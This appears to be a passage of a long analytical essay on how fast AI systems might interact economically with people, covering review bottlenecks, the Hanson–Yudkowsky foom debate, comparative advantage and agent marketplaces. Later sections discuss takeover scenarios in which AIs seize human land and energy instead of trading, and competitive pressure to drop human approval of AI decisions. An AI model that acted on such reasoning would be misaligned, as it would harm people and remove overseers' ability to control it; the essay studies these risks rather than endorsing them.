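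Demirer and colleagues fitted a chain of CES functions to the autocomplete figures, with the output of each stage as an input to the next. The best fit has a σ of 0.25 (r = −3 in the notation above), so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at later stages. With the fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, roughly twice that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues explain this by noting that agents also help with later stages, such as commits and pull requests, where autocomplete does nothing. Weak links therefore explain why so much of the gain disappears before release, but the weak links moved within a few years as the tools improved. The fit is rough, since it assumes the same σ at every stage and no change in how developers divide their time.

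More releases don't necessarily mean more use. Until early 2025, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. Yet the apps launched in a given month got no more ratings in total in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps were flat too. Either the extra apps are poor or people have no more attention to give them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. If attention is the limit, the bottleneck lies outside the software company, and reorganizing the company wouldn't remove it. App store data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

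There is less evidence on finished writing, but the results for books look somewhat different. Demirer and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers still benefited overall, because many titles each served a small audience.

### Review as the bottleneck

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement.

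AI may not account for all of that. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use had not changed that month, they found an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. But the typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the company did not reach its target just by splitting work into smaller pieces.

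Review did become a bottleneck. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than similar changes by the same person. The company responded mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

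This supports the reply that firms can remove slow steps. The company's reviewer pool grew by half, so its volume could have reached only about 1.5 times the old level if each reviewer had kept the same workload and every change had still needed a person. It reached 3.1 times because the company dropped that requirement and gave each reviewer more work. The share of pull requests that went through without any human review rose from about one in nine before the mandate to almost one in three by the end. Firms that remove bottlenecks in this way become more productive, but their output depends less on people.

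It is uncertain whether this lowered the quality of the company's code. Neither the share of changes that developers later had to undo nor the rate of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes rose. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss slow damage, such as code that no one at the company understands anymore.

Wider data are less reassuring. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks, while review time rose by 91 percent and bugs by 9 percent. By May 2026 the company was tracking 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that in this larger group, review time, bugs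 per developer and incidents per pull request were all growing several times faster than the gains. Google's DORA research programme also found in 2025 that organizations using more AI delivered software faster but less stably, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026).

Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other ways, and Faros has a commercial interest in problems that its product can measure. Still, the sources agree that review came under strain. They disagree about whether this harmed the software. The company that He and colleagues studied was probably better placed than most to avoid harm, because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The data all predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so they may overstate how much checking newer models need.

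### The pace of reorganization

Across the economy, gains for individual workers have spread further than gains for their employers. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organizations in May and June of that year. Eighty percent felt AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit. That 37 percent was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of organizations using AI on a large scale had grown from 38 to 44 percent.

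Bottlenecks would produce this pattern, but so would other things. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's developers did. Competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, so that profit doesn't rise. And a company whose gain grew from 1 to 4 percent of profit would count the same in both years. But there is a limit to how much of this last kind of growth could go uncounted, because the share of "high performers", companies that credit AI with at least 5 percent of profit and call its effect significant, also stayed flat, at about 6 percent.

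Those high performers tend to redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing steps. This fits the reply to the weak-link models, though a survey can't establish that redesign caused the profits, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had restricted AI use at about a fifth of organizations, so the slow step is not always a human one.

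Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on improvements in the technology, though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

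Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs, which is one reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases. But they go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, what prevents this now and how regulators would have to change. On this view, trials are slow partly because of rules and habits, which people can change, though at human speed.

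That speed varies widely. The company that He and colleagues studied rebuilt its review process in less than a year because its managers wanted to and needed no outside permission. Even there, the newer parts of the business moved faster. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022. In older ones the increase was about 12 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. But if new code is easier to hand to AI, new firms may have a similar advantage over established ones. Part of the reorganization would then happen through competition, even if old firms didn't change. New firms would have less of an advantage in medicine, because a new drug company has to run the same trials as an old one.

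## Would fast AIs still gain from trading with slow people?

A company that hands its code review to AI still buys its chips, electricity and office space from other people. To do without people altogether, a group of fast AIs would have to make those things itself, along with everything needed to make them. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argues that futurists make this kind of self-sufficiency sound far too easy.

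Hanson suspects that people make this mistake because they still picture a future society as a tribe, like the small groups in which most people lived until a few centuries ago, producing nearly everything they used. Modern wealth depends on a worldwide division of labour. A product on sale in one city often contains parts from several countries and materials from several more. Transporting them costs much less than people gain when each place specializes, partly because specialists who work near one another get better at their trade.

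Hanson finds the same assumption of independence in predictions about space colonies, AI and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Some nanotechnologists imagined a small factory that could make almost any product, including another factory. When Hanson wrote, manufacturing made up about 15 percent of the economy, and its equipment and buildings made up about 5 percent. Control over atoms would directly lower the cost of only that 5 percent. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single device would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without human help.

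Hanson thinks self-sufficiency is possible but that few would choose it. Small isolated groups become more capable as technology improves, but groups of the same size that trade with the world also improve and stay far ahead.

Part of the essay now looks wrong. Hanson expected software to be collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a person in conversation. Single models can now do that, and can also write code and prove theorems. But their makers are still far from self-sufficient, because they need chips from a worldwide supply chain and text that millions of other people wrote.

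### Could one group outgrow the world?

Hanson posted extracts from the essay in 2008, during a long online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself extremely fast. They disagreed mainly about whether one AI or one small group could do this on its own.

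Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about ordinary inventors. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that built software tools to help it build better tools, but the team never came close to overtaking the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky explained this with a calculation. If a group produces 1 percent of the technical progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 percent, because the other 99 percent still comes from the rest of the world at the same pace.

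If the group produced half of the progress it used, the same improvement would speed it up by 25 percent. Yudkowsky expected some technologies to raise this share by letting a group make what it would otherwise have to buy. A software company depends on a chip maker and a power company, but a factory that builds things from individual atoms could make its own computers and solar panels. He accepted that this could happen gradually. For example, a factory might make 99 percent of its own parts and still have to buy one expensive chip.

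A lead in time matters more to a fast mind. Yudkowsky imagined a race to create brain emulations that could do research, in a world that already had atom-scale factories. If the first emulations ran 10,000 times as fast as people, a one-day lead would give them about 27 years of thinking time. He didn't believe the scenario in detail, but used it to argue that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own manufacturing and research.

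Hanson answered that a process can be automatic without being local. One group might automate making motors and another might automate making lenses, and the two could then trade. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does its own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialized machines, even though sending information costs almost nothing. That was a fair description in 2008, but people with laptops now routinely send hard questions to AI models in distant data centres full of specialized chips. In this case cheap communication has led to more division of labour, as Hanson would have expected.

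They also disagreed about how easily AIs could share what they learn. In a 2006 mailing-list message, *Two draft papers*, Hanson noted that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with anyone else. Most innovation still comes from ideas passed between people, because each person invents so little. An AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally before it could pull ahead on its own.

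Yudkowsky thought the advantage would be large, because AIs of different designs would store their knowledge in incompatible ways. In 2008 developers rarely reused what another system had learned, but now they do it all the time. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open model such as Kimi K3 and train it further, and models of different designs can exchange findings in plain English.

Hanson restated his position in *The Age of Em*, a book about brain emulations. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson compares the lone AI that overtakes the world to a comic-book villain and gives 15 reasons to doubt this scenario. One is that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research. Another is that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser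 considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but he agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support these points less strongly than his wording implies.

The arguments so far concern one group against the rest of the world. A worldwide division of labour needs many specialists, but Hanson's argument would still hold if they were all AIs. Yudkowsky similarly argued in the debate that even if AIs everywhere traded with one another and grew together, people would be like "a country that no one can invest in". One AI might be able to adopt another's improvements, but nobody could install them in a human brain.

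### Taking knowledge without giving it back

A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post thought the worry should be companies such as Google rather than isolated groups. These companies draw on everyone else's knowledge but keep part of what they build to themselves. Such a company never has to leave the world economy. It gives up only the money it could have made by selling its private technology, a loss it can absorb a little at a time.

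This might be called one-way integration, and AI companies already practise a version of it. They train models on other people's writing and code, and many keep the resulting parameters secret. They still trade with other people by selling the models' answers, but much of the know-how flows only to the companies.

How far such a company can get ahead depends on how much it invents. Suppose everyone else publishes 100 units of useful improvement a year and the company can use all of it. If it adds one secret unit a year, after ten years it has 1,010 units against everyone else's 1,000, a lead of 1 percent. If fast AI researchers allow it to add 100 secret units a year, it has 2,000 units after ten years, twice as much as everyone else, while still using everything they publish.

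Secrets leak when employees change jobs or rivals take products apart. Hanson thinks that farming and industry left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier leaps in the history of life did, mainly because information had become harder to contain. But a leak helps only those who can use it. If a better way of training AI leaks, a rival company can copy it, but slow people don't become any faster by reading about it.

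### Comparative advantage with a much faster partner

Economists have a standard argument that slow people would still have something to offer. Two centuries ago, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. They gain when each does the work in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning the work for which it gives up less of other goods than the other country would.

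Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 design or carry out 10 inspections, while an AI can make 1,000 designs or carry out 100 inspections. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for every inspection it carries out, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. Both gain if the person carries out inspections for the AI in exchange for designs, at any rate between 0.1 and 10 designs per inspection.

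At a price of 5 designs per inspection, the person spends the hour on 10 inspections and earns 50 designs instead of making 1, a gain of 49. The AI would have needed six minutes to do those inspections, and in that time it can make 100 designs. It pays the person 50, so it gains 50. The two gains total 99 designs at any price in the range, and the price determines how much of that total each side gets.

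| Price of an inspection (in designs) | Person's hourly earnings | Person's gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Ricardo's theorem doesn't settle how the two sides divide the gains, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out. That depends largely on which side is scarcer. If every design needs one inspection, an AI that does nothing but design can keep 100 people busy. With fewer than 100 people per AI, the AI has to do some of the inspecting itself, and competition for inspectors pushes the price up to 10. With more than 100, some people have to go back to designing. The price then falls to 0.1, and people earn no more than they would without trade. (The number of AIs is fixed here, which cheap copying would change.)

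The gains disappear only if the AI has the same lead in every task. If it could do 10,000 inspections an hour, it would be 1,000 times as fast as the person at both jobs. Each could then do ten inspections in the time it takes them to do one design, so neither would have a reason to trade. So far, AI abilities have been more uneven. The AI agents in the timing studies described earlier beat people easily at some office work but lost to them at setting a filter on a web page.

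### The trouble of dealing with people

Yudkowsky once described Ricardo's law as the theorem that unemployment should not exist. He argued that it does exist because hiring people brings burdens that the theorem leaves out, including taxes, minimum wages, training, supervision, checking and the risk of trusting a stranger.

Even small costs of this kind can cancel a very fast employer's gain from trade. The gain from an hour of the person's inspections is 99 designs, which the AI can make in just under six minutes. If the AI has to spend six minutes of each hour explaining the work and checking the results, no price makes the trade worthwhile, even before counting any loss from waiting for the person to finish. A comment under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The parent would be wise to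 refuse, even though the parent has better things to do and the toddler doesn't.

In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people would trade with ants if the two could communicate. People who doubt that AIs would bother with us often cite our lack of trade with ants, but ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. For $5 a day, she guesses, the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. It could also clear pipes, chase off other insects or leave the kitchen when asked. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can tell ants what the job is or what it pays. AIs and people can talk to each other, so that obstacle wouldn't arise.

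Grace partly concedes the best reply to this, which is that ants can do things people can't, but AIs may eventually do everything people can. By then people might be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Grace still expects people to stay useful in some niches for a while. She adds that even a creature with no skills can be worth paying to move out of the way, because that is easier than killing it. People could make such a bargain because they can talk, but they might get nothing more than survival from it.

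### When the gains don't cover the cost of living

Someone who earns 50 designs an hour still has to sell them to pay for food and rent. An eight-hour day earns 400 designs, which bring in $60 if they sell for 15 cents each. If AIs produce so many designs that the price drops to a cent, they bring in $4. That is still far more than the 8 cents the person would make without trade, by designing for eight hours, but nobody could live on either amount in a rich country.

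*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. According to *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, it doesn't determine the number of jobs either. Even without advanced AI, about 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished, although all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

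The economist Tyler Cowen raised the best-known counterexample in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012). Horses were presumably still less bad at some jobs than at others after cars and tractors arrived, but the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, by one commenter's figures, and owners sent many to slaughter. The number has since recovered to 6 or 7 million, largely because people enjoy riding.

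*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives the fullest reply. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at ploughing as at pulling carriages, so trade with horses could bring almost no gain. AI's advantage over people varies much more from task to task. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2. (In the CES example above, wages rose more than fivefold at an elasticity of 2.) Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. And people own the AIs, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

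Tabarrok admits that none of this guarantees higher wages, because the price of what people produce could fall faster than their productivity rises. He would worry if AI stopped getting smarter while robots improved a lot, since people and machines would then be good at the same things.

The point about technology is weaker if AIs can use the same tools. Tractors made farmers richer partly because they needed human drivers. Suppose a new scanner lets the person do 100 inspections an hour instead of 10. If only people can use it, the most a person could earn rises from 100 designs an hour to 1,000. But if the scanner also makes the AI ten times as fast at inspecting, the AI gives up only one design to do an inspection itself, so it will trade no more than that for one of the person's. The most a person can earn is then still 100 designs an hour.

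The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses lost out to engines because city land and the time of the people who looked after horses had become too valuable, and that something similar could happen to people. He is otherwise optimistic, because the computing power AI needs will always be limited, so it makes sense to save it for the most valuable work. If an hour's worth of computing power brings in $1,000 from seeing a patient but $2,000 from electrical engineering, the AI should do the engineering. A human doctor whose appointment is worth only $200 can then keep the patient.

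This protects people only as long as AI is limited by something people don't need, such as computing power. People do need energy and land. Take a household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and pays 15 cents for each, or $4.50. If an AI company can turn a kilowatt-hour into $2 worth of work, it will pay up to $2 for one, and at that price the household's bill would be $60 a day. Food could also become more expensive if solar panels for data centres took up farmland. Smith cites the famines of late nineteenth-century India, which historians think were made worse by growing cash crops.

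Smith doubts it would go that far. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so a chip shortage may hold AI back before an energy shortage does. He also expects governments to limit or tax data centres before they let people starve. In an introduction he added two years later, he says he is in effect arguing for such limits, so his case for good jobs depends partly on politics.

### Taking instead of trading

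Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that a horse never had that choice, since its owner could put it to work or sell it for meat. *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that the theorem shows only that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other, and that one of them might do better still by killing the other and taking its property.

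In the design example, the AI gains 50 designs from each hour of trade at a price of 5. Suppose the person's land and electricity could keep the AI running for an extra 12 minutes in every hour, enough for 200 designs. The AI would then gain more by seizing them than by trading, unless the fight, the penalties and the loss of other partners' trust set it back by more than 150 designs an hour.

A more efficient AI has more to gain from seizing the same resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who makes cat videos using energy that would let an AI make 500 times as many. An AI that valued the videos would have a strong incentive to take the energy. The post concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some protection, but won't protect people who have none.

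Yudkowsky and Hanson had the same disagreement in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people, which would get a payoff of 10 from trading and 1,000 from taking over. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight. But he argued that most rivals in modern societies compete under laws that protect property, and that companies let themselves depend on one another because they expect others to do the same. He also warned that people can cause a war by assuming one is coming. Yudkowsky assumed that one AI already had technology nobody else could match, so his numbers don't help decide whether that would happen.

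Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes some optimists' claim that very capable AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. He could easily spare it, but a stranger can't count on getting it, because he has other things he would rather do with his money. People couldn't be sure of buying the sunlight either, because they would have to use it to make something worth more to the AIs than whatever the AIs could make with it themselves.

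Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. By one estimate he has donated about $100 million, a share of his fortune more than a million times larger than the share Earth would need. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. Yudkowsky had limited his argument to AIs that don't care at all, so the objection doesn't really refute it, but it does show how much depends on what AIs want.

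Another commenter gave a reply that applies even to AIs that are indifferent to people. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it doesn't because the small expense would still exceed the gain. Similarly, people would resist if AIs tried to kill them for their resources, and other AIs might stop trusting the attackers. The attackers would also gain little, since they could get almost the same materials elsewhere. The argument only requires that an attack would harm the AIs more than it benefits them, even if the harm is small.

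Critics of this reply said that advanced enough weapons would bring the cost close to zero. One added that the benefit might not be so small, since extra energy early on would let AIs reach more distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried those stars out of range. The commenter who brought up Costa Rica expected such weapons to develop gradually and spread widely, giving people time to build defences. On that view, people are safest in a world like the one Hanson describes, where no group gets far ahead of the others.

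Even then, the other AIs would have to care how an attacker treated people. AIs that traded under common property laws would have reason to punish theft from one another, but they could agree to exclude people from that protection. Trade does not guarantee the weaker side's safety, since Europeans traded with Native Americans on a large scale and still took most of their land.

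## Why might fast AIs come to deal mostly with one another?

Even if a fast AI gains from trading with a person, it may gain more from making the same trade with another fast AI, which would answer sooner. As Sandberg points out, the slowest participant sets the pace of an exchange, so fast systems have an incentive to talk mostly to each other and limit their contact with people. Milder versions of this already happen when colleagues stop consulting someone who takes days to reply, or when engineers write programs that send as few requests as possible to a slow component.

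Two people negotiating a contract over ten rounds, with each doing an hour of thinking per round, need 20 hours. If an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000) replaces one of them, its ten turns take 36 seconds, but the other person's turns still take ten hours. Two such AIs finish in 72 seconds. Switching from a human counterpart to an AI therefore saves a person at most half the time, but it lets an AI finish (k + 1)/2 times as fast, which is about 500 times as fast in this case and 5.5 times as fast when k is 10.

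### Separate economies that stay joined on paper

An economy is a network of people, firms and AIs linked by their dealings, and the boundary between two economies is where those links become sparse. Members benefit from being in a large network, because a world of billions can keep many more kinds of specialist busy than a village can. AIs that left the human economy would lose some of that benefit. Hanson made a similar argument about futurists' dreams of self-sufficiency.

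AIs might deal mostly with one another because handing work to a person can cost much more than handing it to another AI. Suppose dividing a job among 20 specialists makes it worth $100 more but takes 20 handovers. If a handover between AIs costs 10 cents, the handovers cost $2 in total, and dividing the job is worthwhile. If every handover needs ten minutes from a person who earns $60 an hour, they cost $200, and it is better not to divide the job at all. AIs could therefore develop a fine division of labour among themselves that includes hardly any people, even if no AI ever refused to deal with a person.

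Trade barriers have split economies by making trade across a border expensive. Fast AIs might instead split from the human economy because dealing with one another becomes far cheaper, even if dealing with people costs no more than it does now. AIs and people could still share a currency, a legal system and a stock market, but their connection would be mostly formal if nearly all new products and investments came from dealings between AIs.

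Investors are already funding infrastructure to make it easier for AIs to deal with one another. According to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026), today's search engines, browsers and phone lines are designed for a person at the other end, reading a screen at human speed. Infrastructure designed for agents helps them find and pay one another without using anything made for people to look at. It doesn't have to separate agents from people, since an agent that shops for a family can use it too.

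### What a delay costs

At a k of 1,000, an AI could do six weeks' worth of human thinking in the hour it waits for a reply. A person would get bored waiting six weeks, but an AI needn't, because a program can pause and later resume exactly where it stopped, or do other work in the meantime. An AI that has written to 1,000 people can deal with each reply as it arrives, while its chips run other jobs. Keeping a slow conversation open takes little more than storage for its records.

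The real cost is the delay to the project. A factory that opens a day late makes the same goods, but it makes them all a day later. In a growing economy, money that arrives later is worth less because its owner could have invested it in the meantime. If investments grow as fast as the economy, and the economy doubles every T days, a delay of d days costs this share of the project's value:

1 − 2^(−d/T)

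| Length of delay | Economy grows 3% a year | Economy doubles every year | Economy doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.0003% | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| One day | 0.008% | 0.19% | 2.3% |
| One week | 0.06% | 1.3% | 15% |

For a project worth $1 million, a day's delay costs about $81 if the economy grows 3 percent a year and about $23,000 if it doubles every month. The formula doesn't include the speed ratio k, so at a given growth rate, the delay costs an extremely fast mind no more than it costs a person. Speed matters indirectly, because fast AIs may cause the rapid growth that makes waiting expensive. Even at the 30 percent annual growth that Bayesian Investor forecasts, a day's delay would cost only about 0.07 percent of the project's value.

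The formula can also be used to calculate how much a human check must reduce risk to justify the delay. Suppose a check takes a day and looks for an error that would destroy the whole project. At 3 percent growth, the check is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of that error by more than about 1 in 12,000. With monthly doubling, it has to lower the risk by more than 1 in 44. Many checks that are clearly worthwhile today would not reduce risk enough to justify that delay, particularly when a project needs several in a row. Twenty approvals of a day each would reduce the project's value by 0.16 percent at today's growth and 37 percent with monthly doubling.

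Rapid growth would also make it harder to raise money for slow projects. Sandberg worries that fast computing could push up discount rates even for human activities that haven't sped up. A discount rate measures how much less a future gain is worth than a present one. If money invested elsewhere doubled every month, a clinic that took ten months to build would have to return about 1,000 times its cost to compete. The clinic could lose funding this way even if no AI ever had to wait for its builders or patients.

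The formula leaves out some of the harms and benefits of waiting. If only the first company to finish gets anything, as in a race for a patent, a one-minute delay can lose the whole reward. But Sandberg notes that when computers improve quickly, a long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later on a better machine.

### Competition against human approval

A company may have good reasons for letting people make its decisions and still lose to a competitor that leaves them to AI. Suppose two manufacturers use the same AI to improve a product, and each improvement takes a day to design and cuts costs by 1 percent. One company adopts every improvement at once, while the other waits four days for a manager's approval before it starts on the next. After 100 days, the first has made 100 improvements and cut its costs by 63 percent, and the second has made 20 and cut its costs by 18 percent.

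The manager might prevent mistakes. If about one unapproved change in 60 raised costs by half, and the manager caught all of them, the faster company would on average have no advantage. Competition therefore leads companies to drop human approval first where errors are rare, minor or easy to reverse. This is often true of software, and the company that He and colleagues studied dropped human review for many of its changes.

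The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview with an independent researcher, describes a possible economy in which AIs run some companies entirely. These companies are faster and cheaper than companies that rely on people for decisions, which they gradually drive out of business.

In the interview, Shulman adds an argument about numbers. Capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain uses 20 watts, so if AI hardware became as efficient as a brain, this could power 50,000 brains' worth of AI per person. If each brain's worth were a separate AI and AIs chose their trading partners at random, only about one partner in 50,000 would be a person. AIs would then deal mostly with one another even if they didn't prefer fast partners.

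Shulman also expects countries to compete. If the United States restricted new factories and power plants, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow them and become enormously richer, which would push others to follow. His example concerns building permits, but a country that required human approval of business decisions might face the same pressure.

In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that is better at running businesses. Each replacement is good for profits but removes someone who wanted something besides profit. Alexander extends the process to investors, since an automated fund could beat human managers just by not charging their large fees. The result might be an economy of robot companies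 with robot workers and robot owners, in which people hardly matter to most activity.

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a network of such companies, which he called a "production web". In his story, companies automate their management because automated firms can close more deals, faster. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade with one another so much that as a group they no longer need anything from outside. People can't follow what the network is doing, and it slowly uses up resources that people need but machines don't. Critch's main addition is that this can happen without any single AI intending it.

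Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. States have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in another. For instance, companies that no longer need human workers could use their wealth to oppose laws that would protect those workers.

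These accounts are all scenarios, and none is based on measurements of how quickly firms without human decision-makers displace other firms. Even if competition does remove people from most decisions, that alone doesn't determine what happens to them. Shulman expects people to become very rich if governments keep redistributing even a modest share of output, while in Critch's story people eventually die out.

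### Final buyers and legal owners

One objection to Alexander's scenario is that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, because consumption is the purpose of all the other work. Even a battery company with no human staff has to sell its batteries. Parts of an economy that served only themselves have usually turned out to be bubbles and collapsed. Small bubbles of AI firms trading with one another might likewise collapse before they could combine into a whole economy.

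But bubbles burst when buyers stop putting in outside money, and a group of firms that makes everything it uses may not need any. Robots could mine the metal and build the power plants needed to make more robots. If they produce more than it takes to replace the ones that wear out, their numbers can grow without human customers. Someone would have to give the system growth as a goal, but an owner could in effect do that by telling a fund to reinvest all its profits.

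Human buyers could also become less important even while spending more. If American output doubled every month for half a year while consumer spending rose by 41 percent, consumers' share of output would fall from about 70 percent to about 1.5 percent. A company could then ignore them and still reach almost the whole market.

AIs can also deal mostly with one another while people still decide what the economy produces. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a week in Portugal might set off 300 small deals among the agents of airlines, hotels and insurers. Only the request involves a person, but all 300 deals depend on it. That economy is still integrated, because integration depends on how much of the activity follows from human choices, not on how many of the messages people write.

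People who own the AI firms have a legal claim on the profits and can in principle tell the firms what to do. But an owner's instructions take time, like any other human approval, and the automated fund in the Slate Star Codex essay operates without them. The owner sends money and, with luck, gets back more a few years later. Such an owner earns income from the fast economy but has little influence on its daily dealings.

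The law may still require someone to be responsible for dealings between AIs. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* raises the question of who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. It could be the person who assigned the task, the company that ran the agent, the company that built the model, or the seller. Until courts or legislators decide, a careful company has a reason to keep a person involved in large purchases.

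### A market of AI buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AIs did all the buying and selling. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. A purchase was worth twice the usual price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was that value minus the price paid.

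Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When each agent started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the leading models did worse but still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. The agents had learned useful details, such as whether a restaurant had parking, by asking one another questions.

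When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

They also tended to take the first offer they got, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed of response over quality. That figure compares first offers with third ones, so it doesn't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to win. The advantage was also smaller in some cases. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent, a ratio of about 4.5.

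A restaurant owner who answered messages in person would do badly in such a market, because a reply after ten minutes would arrive after those of every automated rival. Nobody designed the market to exclude slow sellers, and its designers could easily help them, for example by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the buyer together. For many purchases, such as a new roof, the customer would lose nothing by waiting a day.

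These models are now old, and 2026 tests of newer ones give mixed results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each with the order reversed. Five small open models picked whichever hotel came first at least 88 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, took account of the hotels themselves, and more capable models generally chose more consistently.

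The order in which options are listed still strongly affects what some newer models choose, though. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied how agents choose software tools from a public directory. When two tools had identical descriptions, two small versions of GPT-5.4 favoured the first by about 72 percentage points, while Claude tended to favour the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shoppers strongly favoured earlier options.

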